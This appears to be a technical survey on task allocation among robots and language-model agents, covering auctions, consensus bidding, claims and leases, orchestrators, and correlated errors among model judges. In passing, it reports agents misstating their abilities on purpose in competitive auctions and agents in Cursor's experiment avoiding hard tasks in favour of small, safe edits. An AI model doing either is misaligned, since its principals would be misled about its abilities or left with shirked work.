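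"Very hard" here means NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast for large cases. The classification also assumes that tasks are independent and that a robot's value for one task doesn't depend on who does the others. The second assumption fails when robots obstruct one another on a shared road.

Gerkey and Matarić define a robot's value for a task as the expected quality of its work minus the expected cost. If the cost is higher than the quality, they set the value to zero, because the robot would do better to skip the task.

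Take two helpers and two needs, where each helper can take one need. The numbers are values after subtracting costs, and they differ from those in the four-need example:

| | Need A | Need B |
|---|---|---|
| Helper 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Helper 2 | 8 | −3 |

A simple rule accepts the highest bid first, removes that helper and that need, and repeats. It gives A to helper 1 for 9. Helper 2 would lose 3 by serving B, so B goes unserved and the total is 9. The best assignment sends helper 1 to B and helper 2 to A, for a total of 4 + 8 = 12. Helper 1 is better at serving A than helper 2 is, but only helper 1 can usefully serve B.

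The highest-bid-first rule always achieves at least half of the best total. Each pairing it accepts can block at most two pairings from the best assignment, one with the same helper and one with the same need. Neither can be worth more than the accepted pairing, or the rule would have taken it earlier. Anecdotal evidence suggests the rule usually does much better than half. Gerkey and Matarić found that several well-known robot systems used some form of it.

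Small teams have little reason to accept the loss. The Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, finds the best assignment. On a 700 MHz computer, Gerkey and Matarić used it to solve random problems with tens of robots and tasks in under a millisecond, and with 300 of each in under a second. They suggest that teams of up to about 200 robots broadcast all their values and calculate the assignment centrally.

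### Auctions with prices

An auction can also find the best assignment if its prices rise with demand. Suppose needs A and B both start at a price of zero, and each helper wants the one with the larger profit, which is its value minus the price. Both helpers want A, so its price rises. At a price of 5, helper 1 would make a profit of 4 from either need and can switch to B, whose price is still zero. Helper 2 stays with A and makes a profit of 3. The rising price leaves A with helper 2, which would lose more value than helper 1 by switching to B.

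When no two helpers want the same need, the assignment has the highest possible total. The profits and prices add up to that total, which here is 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. In practice, prices rise in steps, and bidding takes longer when the steps are smaller.

Even with prices, somebody still has to record which helper holds which need. In the four-need example, prices of 6, 2, 1 and 0 would leave every helper with a profit of 4 whichever need it chose, so identical helpers looking only at those prices could all choose A. The auction separates them because each need has a current highest bidder.

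Many systems instead auction tasks one at a time as they arrive. Gerkey and Matarić's system, MURDOCH, gives each new task to the fittest free robot and never reassigns it, so the result can depend on the order in which tasks arrive. If A comes first in the two-helper example, helper 1 takes it and the total is 9. If B comes first, helper 1 takes B, which leaves A for helper 2, and the total is 12.

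Gerkey and Matarić say this method guarantees at least one-third of the best total, but that can't hold for arbitrary values. Suppose the first task is worth 1 to helper 1 and 0.9 to helper 2, and the second is worth 100 to helper 1 and nothing to helper 2. Helper 1 takes the first task and is unavailable for the second, so the total is 1 instead of 100.9. The theorem behind the guarantee requires values to behave like distances between points, which rules out such cases. Letting helpers trade tasks later can repair a bad early award. In the two-helper example with A and B, both helpers would gain if helper 2 bought A from helper 1 for 6 and helper 1 then served B.

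### Agreeing without an auctioneer

A central auctioneer can fail or be out of range. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents a method for a fleet of autonomous vehicles to divide tasks without one. In its *consensus-based bundle algorithm*, each helper keeps a list of the tasks it plans to do, called its bundle. It also records the highest bid it knows of for every task and which helper made it. The helpers then alternate between two steps.

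In the first step, each helper works out how much value each task would add to its bundle. It considers only tasks for which this value exceeds the highest bid it knows of, adds the one with the highest value to its bundle and records that value as its bid. It repeats this until the bundle is full or no remaining task is worth adding.

In the second step, helpers exchange their records with the neighbours they can reach. The higher bid for a task wins, and helpers use time stamps to help replace outdated information. A helper that finds it has been outbid drops the task, along with every task it added to its bundle after that one.

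A helper that loses a task also drops the later tasks in its plan, because its bids on them are out of date. Suppose a helper could gain 5 by going straight to need C, but it plans to serve A first and would reach C late, so it bids only 3. If it loses A, it can go straight to C, so it withdraws the bid of 3 and can bid 5 in the next round.

Choi and colleagues prove that the helpers eventually agree on an assignment without conflicts, provided the scores have *diminishing marginal gain*, meaning that adding a task to a helper's bundle never makes another task more valuable to that helper. Information must also be able to travel between all the helpers, directly or through others. If the group splits into two parts that can't communicate, each part may assign a helper to the same need.

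Under these conditions, no helper can beat the highest bid in the group, so that bid's task is settled once every helper has heard about it. The same then happens with the highest remaining bid, and so on. In a fixed network, each task takes at most as many rounds of messages as there are links between the two most distant helpers. Four helpers in a line are at most three links apart, so they can settle four tasks within twelve rounds.

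This order is the same as accepting the highest bid first, so the algorithm also guarantees 50% of the best total. It has the same weakness. In the two-helper example, if each bundle has room for one task, both helpers bid on A, helper 2 loses, and B goes unserved.

The helpers only need to agree on the winning bids, so they don't need identical information about the world. If each robot instead calculated the whole assignment from its own map, small differences between the maps could send two robots to the same target. But the guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the scores, so a helper that overestimates itself can win a task it does badly.

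The condition on scores may also fail for language-model agents. An agent that has learned the background for one chapter of a report can often write a related chapter with less work, so winning the first task makes the second more valuable to it. Robots face the same problem when two needs are in the same distant place and getting there takes most of the effort. A helper that loses the first task must then lower its bid on the second, and the group can keep reopening assignments it had settled.

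### Taking over a stalled task

Contract Net managers watch for contractors that fail, but a helper may keep working without achieving anything. *ALLIANCE* (Parker, 1998) gives an example in which one robot unloads boxes from a truck into temporary storage and another carries them from there to conveyor belts. The first robot's camera gets dirty and stops picking up the boxes, but the robot doesn't detect the fault and continues to announce that it is unloading. A manager that relied on silence as the sign of failure would not notice the problem.

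In Parker's ALLIANCE system, nobody awards tasks. Each robot broadcasts what it is doing and keeps a number for each task that represents its motivation to do it. When that number reaches a threshold, the robot starts the task. The number grows quickly if nobody is doing the task and slowly if a teammate reports working on it. Parker calls this growth *impatience*. A teammate's reports can slow it only for a limited time.

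Suppose the threshold is 100, and motivation grows by 10 a minute for a neglected task and by 2 a minute for one that a teammate has taken. A robot starting from zero takes on a neglected task after 10 minutes. If a teammate has taken the task and the robot trusts the teammate's reports for 20 minutes, its motivation reaches 40. Its motivation then grows at the faster rate, and the robot takes over 26 minutes after it started. If the teammate finishes before then, sensors show the task no longer needs doing and the robot's motivation drops to zero.

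A second process, *acquiescence*, makes a robot more likely to give up a task the longer it keeps failing. In the truck example, the second robot becomes impatient because no boxes are arriving and starts unloading, and the first robot then gives up. A robot can also abandon a task after a longer time if no other robot has taken over, so it doesn't stay stuck.

The rates set the balance between duplicated effort and delay. Robots that grow impatient too quickly take over tasks that a slower teammate would have finished, while robots that grow impatient too slowly leave stalled tasks waiting. If robots with identical rates start together, they will reach the threshold at the same moment and may all choose the same task before hearing one another's broadcasts. An extension called L-ALLIANCE adjusts the rates by learning from experience.

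Parker acknowledges that skipping negotiation may reduce efficiency, but argues that schemes like the Contract Net do too little to address what happens after a task is awarded. She demonstrated ALLIANCE on a team of real robots that had to find and move two simulated waste spills. She also suggests combining the two approaches. Helpers could then bid for tasks at the start and use impatience to recover any that stall.

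### Bids from language models

Designers have adapted these schemes for language-model agents. In the version of the Contract Net described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a manager announces a task to the candidate agents and gives them ten seconds to respond. Each bid includes how long the agent expects to take, how confident it is and what resources it needs.

Bids from language-model agents are harder to state accurately than those in Smith's example, where a computer only had to list its sensors. *COALESCE* (2025), which examines how these agents could outsource tasks to one another, notes that their skills are often qualitative and that the same skill may work on one attempt and fail on the next. This makes it harder for a manager to compare bids or judge whether a contractor can deliver.

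In the SquidAgent tests, models predicted the length of their output fairly well but could barely predict how long the work would take. A manager that compared bids by promised completion time would therefore choose almost at random, while bids stated in tokens would be more informative. The models made these predictions for planning, though, and agents competing for a task might estimate differently.

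Competition can also make honest errors worse, because the winner is often the agent that overestimated itself most, an effect economists call the *winner's curse*. Suppose four agents are equally good at a task, and their estimates of their chance of success vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest of the four will be about 10 points too high.

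*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) auctions individual reasoning steps to different models and tools. It awards them by *calibrated* competence, which adjusts an agent's stated confidence to match how well it actually performs. If one model states 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time, and another states 80% and is right 80% of the time, calibration favours the second despite its lower stated confidence.

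Across five main benchmarks, Agora did better than or about as well as three alternatives with the same models available: using a single model, routing each problem to a chosen model, and trying models in sequence until one gave an acceptable answer. This suggests that corrected bids can help match tasks to specialists. It is weaker evidence about duplicated effort, because Agora divided the steps of a problem among models and tools rather than deciding which of several needs to serve.

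When agents work for different owners, they may also misreport their abilities on purpose. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a message format for sealed-bid auctions over A2A, a standard for communication between agents. Each bid includes a cryptographic commitment that prevents the agent from changing its bid after learning what others offered.

The format is for a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the others. In the two-helper example, helper 1 would earn 9 at A if helper 2 were absent, but it earns 4 at B when helper 2 takes A. Helper 2 therefore pays 5 and keeps 3. That 3 is also what helper 2 adds to the group, since the best total is 12 with it and 9 without. The calculation resembles a difference reward, except that the remaining helper can move when the other is absent.

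These payments remove the incentive to lie. If helper 1 exaggerated its value for A and won it, it would pay the 8 that helper 2 lost and keep only 1, compared with 4 for going to B. This holds only if the auctioneer finds the best assignment for the reported values, so it fails under the highest-bid-first rule. The payments also don't help when a helper sincerely but wrongly believes it can do a task.

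### Needs nobody announces

All of these methods start from a list of known tasks, so they can't direct helpers to a need that nobody has noticed. In the Contract Net, managers announce the tasks. In the bundle algorithm, helpers must know a task exists before they can score it. An ALLIANCE robot grows impatient only about tasks its designers equipped it to recognise.

When the network is busy, Smith's protocol also lets an idle computer advertise that it is available, and a manager with a suitable task can award it that task directly. But the computer can receive only tasks that a manager already has. In Carlini's compiler project, an auction could have given the visible kernel bug to one agent and kept the other fifteen from overwriting its fix. Those fifteen would have had nothing to bid on until a new test exposed the other bugs.

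## Locks, task boards and assigned roles among language-model agents

In most teams of language-model agents, an agent picks a task, records a claim where the others can see it, and starts work. This is simpler than bidding because it requires no manager and few messages. But it prevents duplicated effort only if two agents can't both claim the same task and every agent checks the claims before it starts.

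### Claiming a task in one step

Suppose agents claim tasks by writing their names on a shared list. Two agents read the list and see that task A is free. The first writes its name beside A, and a moment later the second does too, so both work on A even though both checked first. If the second name replaces the first, the list will also show only one of the two agents working on A.

Language models may think for a minute or more between reading and writing, and copies of one model are likely to make the same choice in the meantime. In the run where three agents claimed the same number-formatting function, Mieczkowski and colleagues had shown all three the same list of free tasks, and the agents replied at the same time, so none could have seen the others' claims.

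An *atomic* claim removes the gap between the check and the write by combining them in one operation that no other agent can interrupt. For example, operating systems have a command that creates a file only if no file with that name exists. If two agents use it to create the same file, one succeeds and the other gets an error, so the second agent knows to choose another task. This works even if the agents are identical, because the computer has to carry out one of the commands first.

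Mieczkowski and colleagues used this command to lock files while agents edited them. Their self-organising teams still overwrote finished work, presumably because an agent could take the lock as soon as another released it. Locking a file during an edit stops two agents from writing to it at once, but an agent's claim on a task has to last until the task is done.

Carlini relied on Git, a program that tracks changes to shared code. Each of his sixteen agents worked on its own copy of the project. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after the task and sent this change to the shared copy. Git rejects changes from a copy that is out of date, so if two agents claimed the same task, the slower one had to fetch the latest version, where it would find the other's file.

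Two agents can still claim the same task. If their claim files have the same name and identical contents, Git merges them without reporting a conflict, so each file should contain something unique, such as the agent's number. Both claims also succeed if the agents describe the same work in different words, such as "parse_if_statement" and "fix_if_parsing".

### When an agent stops before it finishes

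Carlini's agents deleted their own claim files when they finished a task. One agent accidentally shut down the program that kept it running. If an agent stops like that while it holds a claim, the file remains, and the others avoid a task that nobody is doing.

A *lease* solves this by expiring after a set time unless the agent renews it. With ten-minute leases that agents renew every three minutes, a task becomes free at most ten minutes after its agent stops running. A shorter lease frees abandoned tasks sooner, but an agent that is merely slow may lose its task to another agent, and both will then be working on it. The slow agent may also overwrite the other's work when it finishes. To prevent the overwriting, the system can number the leases on each task and reject work that arrives under an old number.

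An ordinary program should renew the leases because, as Carlini notes, Claude can't tell the time. But the program may keep renewing the lease of an agent stuck in a loop, much as Parker's robot with the dirty camera kept announcing that it was unloading boxes. Renewing a lease only after some sign of progress, such as a newly passing test, would be safer.

*Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding* summarizes an account by Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, of an early design in which agents held locks too long, did not release them or failed while holding them. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three. Cursor's experiments eventually involved hundreds of agents writing over a million lines of code for a single project, Willison (2026) reported in January in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*.

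Leases would have freed the forgotten locks but not shortened the wait for a lock that every agent needs. If every agent needs the same lock for 40% of its working time, the team can't do more than 2.5 agents' worth of work, however many agents it has, because only one can hold the lock at a time. A separate claim for each task avoids this queue, because an agent that finds one task taken can move on to another.

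Cursor next let every agent read the shared state freely, and rejected a write if the state had changed since the agent read it. This was less fragile because there were no locks for agents to forget to release. But the agents all had equal status, and they avoided hard tasks and made small, safe edits. Claims can keep agents from starting a task that another agent has taken, but they don't get any agent to take on a hard task.

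### A compiler in separable pieces

Carlini's compiler project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions of Claude Opus 4.6, and it cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, though it still uses GCC for one small part on x86 machines. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so an agent had to read claim files and progress notes to learn what the others were doing.

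Claims suited the work on the compiler because it came in separate pieces. While hundreds of tests were failing independently, an agent could claim one and fix it without waiting for the rest. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different existing program to compile, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua.

The Linux kernel did not divide into independent tasks, and all sixteen agents got stuck on the same bug. A better way of claiming tasks would not have helped much. If one agent had claimed the whole kernel, the other fifteen would have had no part of it to work on. If they had claimed different parts, each would still have had to get past the same bug first.

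Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, which let agents test the files separately. GCC already compiles the kernel correctly, so if the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. If one of 64 files was faulty, recompiling half of the remaining candidates each time would isolate it in six tries.

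Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

Carlini used a similar idea to save time on testing. An agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests instead of all of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when its changes had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so the team still covered all the tests.

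Claiming a task also doesn't prevent duplicated work inside it. Two agents with different tasks may need the same small function, and Carlini found that language models often rewrite code that already exists. He assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and others to work on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of its output, the overall design and the documentation.

Carlini's account shows where claim files stop working, but he didn't run a second team without them, so it doesn't show how much duplicated effort they prevented.

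### Claims that other agents don't read

In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a task claim that failed because another agent didn't read it. They examined a run of CORAL, a system in which agents choose their own experiments and share notes and results. In that run, four agents were rewriting libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in assembly language.

Agents 1 and 2 started from equivalent versions of the code, and both added a check for duplicate attribute names. Agent 1 submitted its change first and raised the best score from 8.42 to 8.74. Two minutes later, agent 2 submitted an almost identical change and also scored 8.74. Agent 2 had looked at the shared record only at the start of its session, before agent 1's change appeared there.

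Both agents noticed the duplication. Agent 2 then posted a note claiming the next improvement, a check on reserved name prefixes, so that its teammates would not work on it too. Agent 1, which had last listed the notes before this one appeared, made the same improvement and raised the score to 9.79. Agent 2 later submitted its own version with the same result. The agents had duplicated two pieces of work within 13 minutes.

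An atomic claim would have prevented this only if agent 1 had needed one before it could start. CORAL's notes were announcements that an agent could miss without consequence. CORAL's scoring didn't discourage duplication either. It compared each attempt with the version that attempt started from, not with the team's best, so it recorded both of agent 2's attempts as improvements. Full-value rewards in the four-need example have the same fault, since they reward every helper at A as if it were the only one there.

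Shared notes can also cause duplication. In another CORAL run, an agent found an old note about a useful feature that the leading version lacked. It restored the feature and raised the best score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two teammates then restored the same feature without improving the best score. One had read the same note before the first agent's result appeared.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents DeLM, a system that makes claims harder to miss. Agents take tasks from a queue in which the first claim wins, and each agent can hold only one unfinished claim. Their instructions tell them to read the shared record before starting a new subproblem and before submitting a solution. The software also shows which agents are still running, so the others don't have to wait for one that has stopped. As with an automatically renewed lease,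 this doesn't reveal whether a running agent is stuck.

In one DeLM run, four agents were designing an optical device, and two of them began adjusting the widths and positions of the same ports. One of the two noticed the other's claim, possibly by luck, while copying a shared file. It stopped its search and went back to improving the pattern of the device's material. The queue hadn't prevented the overlap, perhaps because differently worded tasks led to the same adjustments.

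Mao and colleagues tested DeLM by removing one feature at a time, using two agents on ten long programming and system-administration tasks. The table shows the team's speed relative to a single agent using the same model, so a value below 1 means the team was slower.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Direct messages instead of a shared record | 1.09 | 1.03 |
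| Results shared only after a subtask is finished | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claims and status hidden | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Hiding claims and status slowed the teams most. Mao and colleagues report that agents then tended to claim overlapping work and discovered the overlap only after both had spent time on it. However, removing any one of the three features eliminated nearly all of the speedup. The features may depend on one another, so the slowdown from hiding claims and status probably wasn't due to duplicated effort alone.

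Reading the record accounted for 1.7% to 3.7% of total spending with Opus 5.5 and 7.7% to 17.7% with GPT-6 Astra. The higher figure in each range came from teams of four. Those teams finished the ten tasks sooner than pairs did, but their accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower. Mao and colleagues suggest that agents in larger teams copy more of their solutions from one another, so one faulty part can cause errors in several submissions.

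### Sharing results

A shared record can also hold finished results, which other agents can use instead of redoing the work. Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Share* with several teams of agents that all tried to answer the same question. The teams were meant to try different approaches, but they often repeated the same web searches or wrote equivalent code. In their system, a small model decides after each step whether to store the result. Every team sees a summary of each stored result, about 15 to 20 words long, and can open the full version.

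With three teams running GPT-5.1, selective storage cut the average time on AssistantBench, a set of 181 web tasks, from 1,389 to 882 seconds and raised accuracy from 24.0% to 26.7%. Storing every step was faster, at 784 seconds, but accuracy fell to 23.0%. On GAIA, another set of research tasks, storing every step reduced accuracy from 47.9% to 44.2%, while selective storage raised it to 49.1%.

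The time savings are more convincing than the accuracy gains, which amount to a handful of tasks. Fioresi and colleagues attribute the harm from storing everything to irrelevant or misleading entries. The selective version still stored 85% of all steps, so leaving out a small share of bad ones may have been enough to avoid this harm.

The memory also cut running time on GAIA by 29% with two teams, 39% with five and 26% with ten. But a memory of finished steps can't stop two teams from starting the same search at the same moment. Preventing that requires a record of what each team is about to do.

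### Letting one agent assign the work

In Zhang and colleagues' own system, an agent called the Advisor reads a summary of all the results so far and gives each Worker a different experiment, so the system doesn't rely on agents to read one another's claims. The Workers can't see one another's work.

The researchers tested the Advisor's effect on the libexpat task by letting the Advisor write assignments but withholding them from the Workers. At one point, it proposed name handling, text decoding and XML declarations for the three Workers. Without seeing the assignments, all three chose text decoding, and none improved on their starting score of 17.78. All three Workers also chose the same feature at some point in each of the other two runs.

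These are selected examples, so they don't show how often Workers duplicate one another. But teams without assignments made less progress on average in every comparison that Zhang and colleagues ran. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens. The work was fairly easy to divide, since a library like libexpat has many features that agents can add separately.

Cursor also moved to assigned work. Willison describes planners and sub-planners that create tasks, workers that carry them out, and a judge that decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. According to ZenML, which maintains a database of case studies of deployed language models, workers don't coordinate with one another, and each cycle starts afresh to limit drift. ZenML credits this design with solving most of the coordination problems. That conclusion appears to rest on Cursor's experience with its own project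 rather than a controlled comparison.

An orchestrator can also slow a team down. In one task that Mao and colleagues examined, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents. Across the ten tasks, Opus 5.5 took 139 minutes on average with subagents, compared with 131 for a single agent, and cost about 50% more. With GPT-6 Astra, subagents cut the time from 27 to 20 minutes but cost 2.9 times as much. Even with an orchestrator, subagents that didn't know about one another repeated parts of the same investigation.

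Fixed assignments cause delays even without an orchestrator. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how far the slowest agent lagged behind the average in each round. The median gap was 2.64 seconds for teams with preassigned tasks and 1.42 seconds for self-organising teams, whose faster agents could pick up unfinished work. In one run, a single agent held all the remaining tasks. An idle teammate kept offering help and congratulating it, and 45% of the replies in the run contributed nothing.

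### Keeping to separate files

Agents can also avoid conflict by working only on files they own. In Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents shared a forum and a code repository. As the swarms grew, the share of pull requests merged fell, most steeply for the two older models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but most stayed open.

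Anthropic also measured how much agents wrote code in the same files. For each file an agent worked on, it calculated the proportion that other agents had written. It then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written a larger part. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, the others' shares are 10% and 90%, and the weighted average is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%.

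This measure confirmed that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had avoided conflict by hardly sharing code, unlike Sonnet 5. But merge rates don't measure duplicated effort, because two agents could build the same feature in separate files and get both versions merged. They also don't measure useful work, since every swarm produced a bad, barely playable game.

In this experiment, assigning roles made little difference compared with simply telling the agents to form teams. Some swarms were told to form particular teams, such as programmers, artists and testers. In others, one agent was designated chief executive and the rest were told to take assignments from it.

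This seems to conflict with the benefits of the Advisor, possibly because Zhang and colleagues' software enforced the division of work by hiding everything outside their assigned work from the Workers, whereas Anthropic's agents could see the whole project and might have ignored the chief executive. Building one coherent game may also be harder to divide than adding features to a library. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

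### What each method prevents and costs

| Method | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claim | Two agents taking the same named task | The same work under two names; abandoned claims | Managing leases; queues if many agents need one lock |
| Shared board | Overlap that agents read about in time | Agents miss a claim or all act on the same note | Reading and writing entries |
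| Orchestrator | Agents all choosing the most obvious task | Overlapping assignments; a slow agent holding up the rest | Planning and waiting |
| Separate files | Agents overwriting one another | Two versions of the same feature | Less building on one another's work |

These methods work well together, because an orchestrator can divide the tasks while a board reveals any overlaps that remain. *Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines all of them except atomic claims in a system that fills large tables with information from the web, such as every concert a singer gave over fifteen years. An orchestrator gives each of up to ten workers a separate part of the table. Every worker can read the whole board but write only in its own section, and locks protect the updates.

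On a test with 200 such tables, the full system got 38.5% exactly right. Without the board, it got 27.5%. The orchestrator had also learned rules for dividing up different kinds of request, such as splitting by time period, and without these rules the system got only 7.0% right. In this test, dividing the work well mattered much more than letting the workers see one another's progress. But the orchestrator had learned its rules from modified versions of the test's own requests, so they may help less with unfamiliar ones.

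## When a second helper is worth having

Claims, task boards and orchestrators are all meant to keep a second helper away from a need that already has one. That makes sense in the four-need example, where one helper always succeeds. When helpers can fail, a second one can insure against the first one's failure or check its work.

### The value of a backup

Suppose each helper succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a need worth V is met if at least one of its helpers succeeds. (A need like E, which takes two helpers at once, is a different case.) The k-th helper makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other k − 1 all fail, so on average it adds

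V × p × (1 − p)<sup>k−1</sup>.

If p is 0.5, the first helper at A, B, C or D adds 5, 3, 2.5 or 2. A second helper at A adds 2.5, which is more than the first helper at D. One helper at each need gives an expected G of 12.5, while two at A, one at B and one at C give 13. The less reliable the helpers are, the more they should crowd together:

| Each helper's chance of success | Best number at A, B, C, D | Expected G | Expected G with one at each need |
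|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the arrangement that wasted three helpers when success was certain has become the best one.

A second helper at A is worth more than a first helper at D if 10 × p × (1 − p) is more than 4 × p, which means the chance of failure (1 − p) must be above 4/10. For any two needs, a second helper is worth more than a first helper elsewhere if the chance of failure is greater than the value of the unserved need divided by the value of the need that already has a helper.

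The backup can start later. If the fourth helper waits to see what happens at A, it can try A again if the first attempt fails, adding 5 on average, or go to D if that attempt succeeds, adding 2. The helper then adds 3.5 on average, and the expected G rises from 13 to 14. A lease works this way when it frees a stopped agent's task. But waiting takes time, and somebody has to notice that the first attempt failed.

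### Helpers that fail together

If all the helpers run the same model, they may all fail at the same needs. In the extreme case, a second helper at A adds nothing, so two at A, one at B and one at C give only 10.5. One helper at each need gives 12.5, which is again the better choice.

Most cases lie in between. Let ρ be the correlation between two helpers' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If both have the same success rate, they both fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + ρ × p × (1 − p). Subtracting this from the first helper's chance of failing, 1 − p, gives the chance that the second helper rescues the need. The second helper therefore adds

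V × p × (1 − p) × (1 − ρ).

With p at 0.5, a second helper at A adds 2.5 × (1 − ρ), which is more than a first helper at D adds only if ρ is below 0.2. This threshold is the same whether the failures coincide because the helpers think alike or because some needs are hard.

### Programs written more than once

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers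 ran it on a million more.

Every version passed more than 99% of the million tests, but at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of them. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Some students had made the same geometry mistake when checking whether three points lie on a line. They looked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

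Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one program, and they originally concluded that extra versions might still help, though less than if the versions failed independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. It appeared in programs by different agents and in different programming languages.

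Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests. The other programs averaged about 173 failures on their own. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst trios still failed 419 tests.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five solutions achieved about 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently, and only about a quarter when all the solutions came from one model. Varying the prompt made little difference. The best pair of models was no more reliable (97%) than the stronger of the two alone (98%). The researchers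 left out the largest models, partly because of cost.

### How alike are the errors of newer models?

Much of the evidence on newer models comes from tests of judges, which are models that grade or compare answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) all report how strongly judges' errors correlate. The last column below uses the factor 1 − ρ from the formula above.

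| Judges | Source | Average error correlation | Second helper's value compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 79% |
| Pairs from different model families | *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 66% |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 61% |
| Pairs from the same model family | *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 44% |

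All of these correlations are above 0.2, though the first is only slightly above. If helpers with a 50% success rate failed together this often, the fourth helper in the running example should go to D. However, judges choose among only a few labels, while agents that write code or search the web may have more ways to fail differently.

The strongest models in the table had the most correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among more than 350 older models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. More accurate pairs matched more often, even when the two models came from different companies.

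The evidence conflicts on whether choosing a second helper from a different company helps. In *SynthAVE*, judges from different families had less correlated errors. But Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered it to 0.07.

Forecasts may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

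### A second helper as a check

A second helper can also be useful when it doesn't supply the answer, because a disagreement shows that at least one helper is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much. The comparison couldn't identify the faulty program, but the aircraft had backup procedures for landing without the system.

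A second judge won't catch errors it shares with the first. The three leading judges in the table each chose the better of two responses about 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, a second judge would catch 92% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, it would catch only about 40%. A small open model that is right 66% of the time would catch about 55%, because its errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the first judge's. But it would also dispute the first judge's correct choice in about 30% of all cases, compared with 3% for the stronger second judge. Whether the small model is worth adding depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

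Voting among several helpers has the same weakness. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), of the company Lyzr, calculate that if five agents are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 0.11%. But if 1% of tasks led every agent to the same wrong answer, the error rate would be at least 1%, about nine times as high.

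### Picking the right attempt

The formula for a backup counts a need as met if any of its helpers succeeds. That is reasonable for a bug with a reliable test, because the test shows which fix works. For many other tasks, someone has to recognise the right answer among several.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. The best single model scored 90.5%. Voting among Kohli's nine judges also had little or no advantage over using the best judge. The majority scored 72.0% on one dataset, against 71.8% for the best judge, and 77.7% on another, against 84.2%. But someone must first test the models on similar questions to find out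 which is best.

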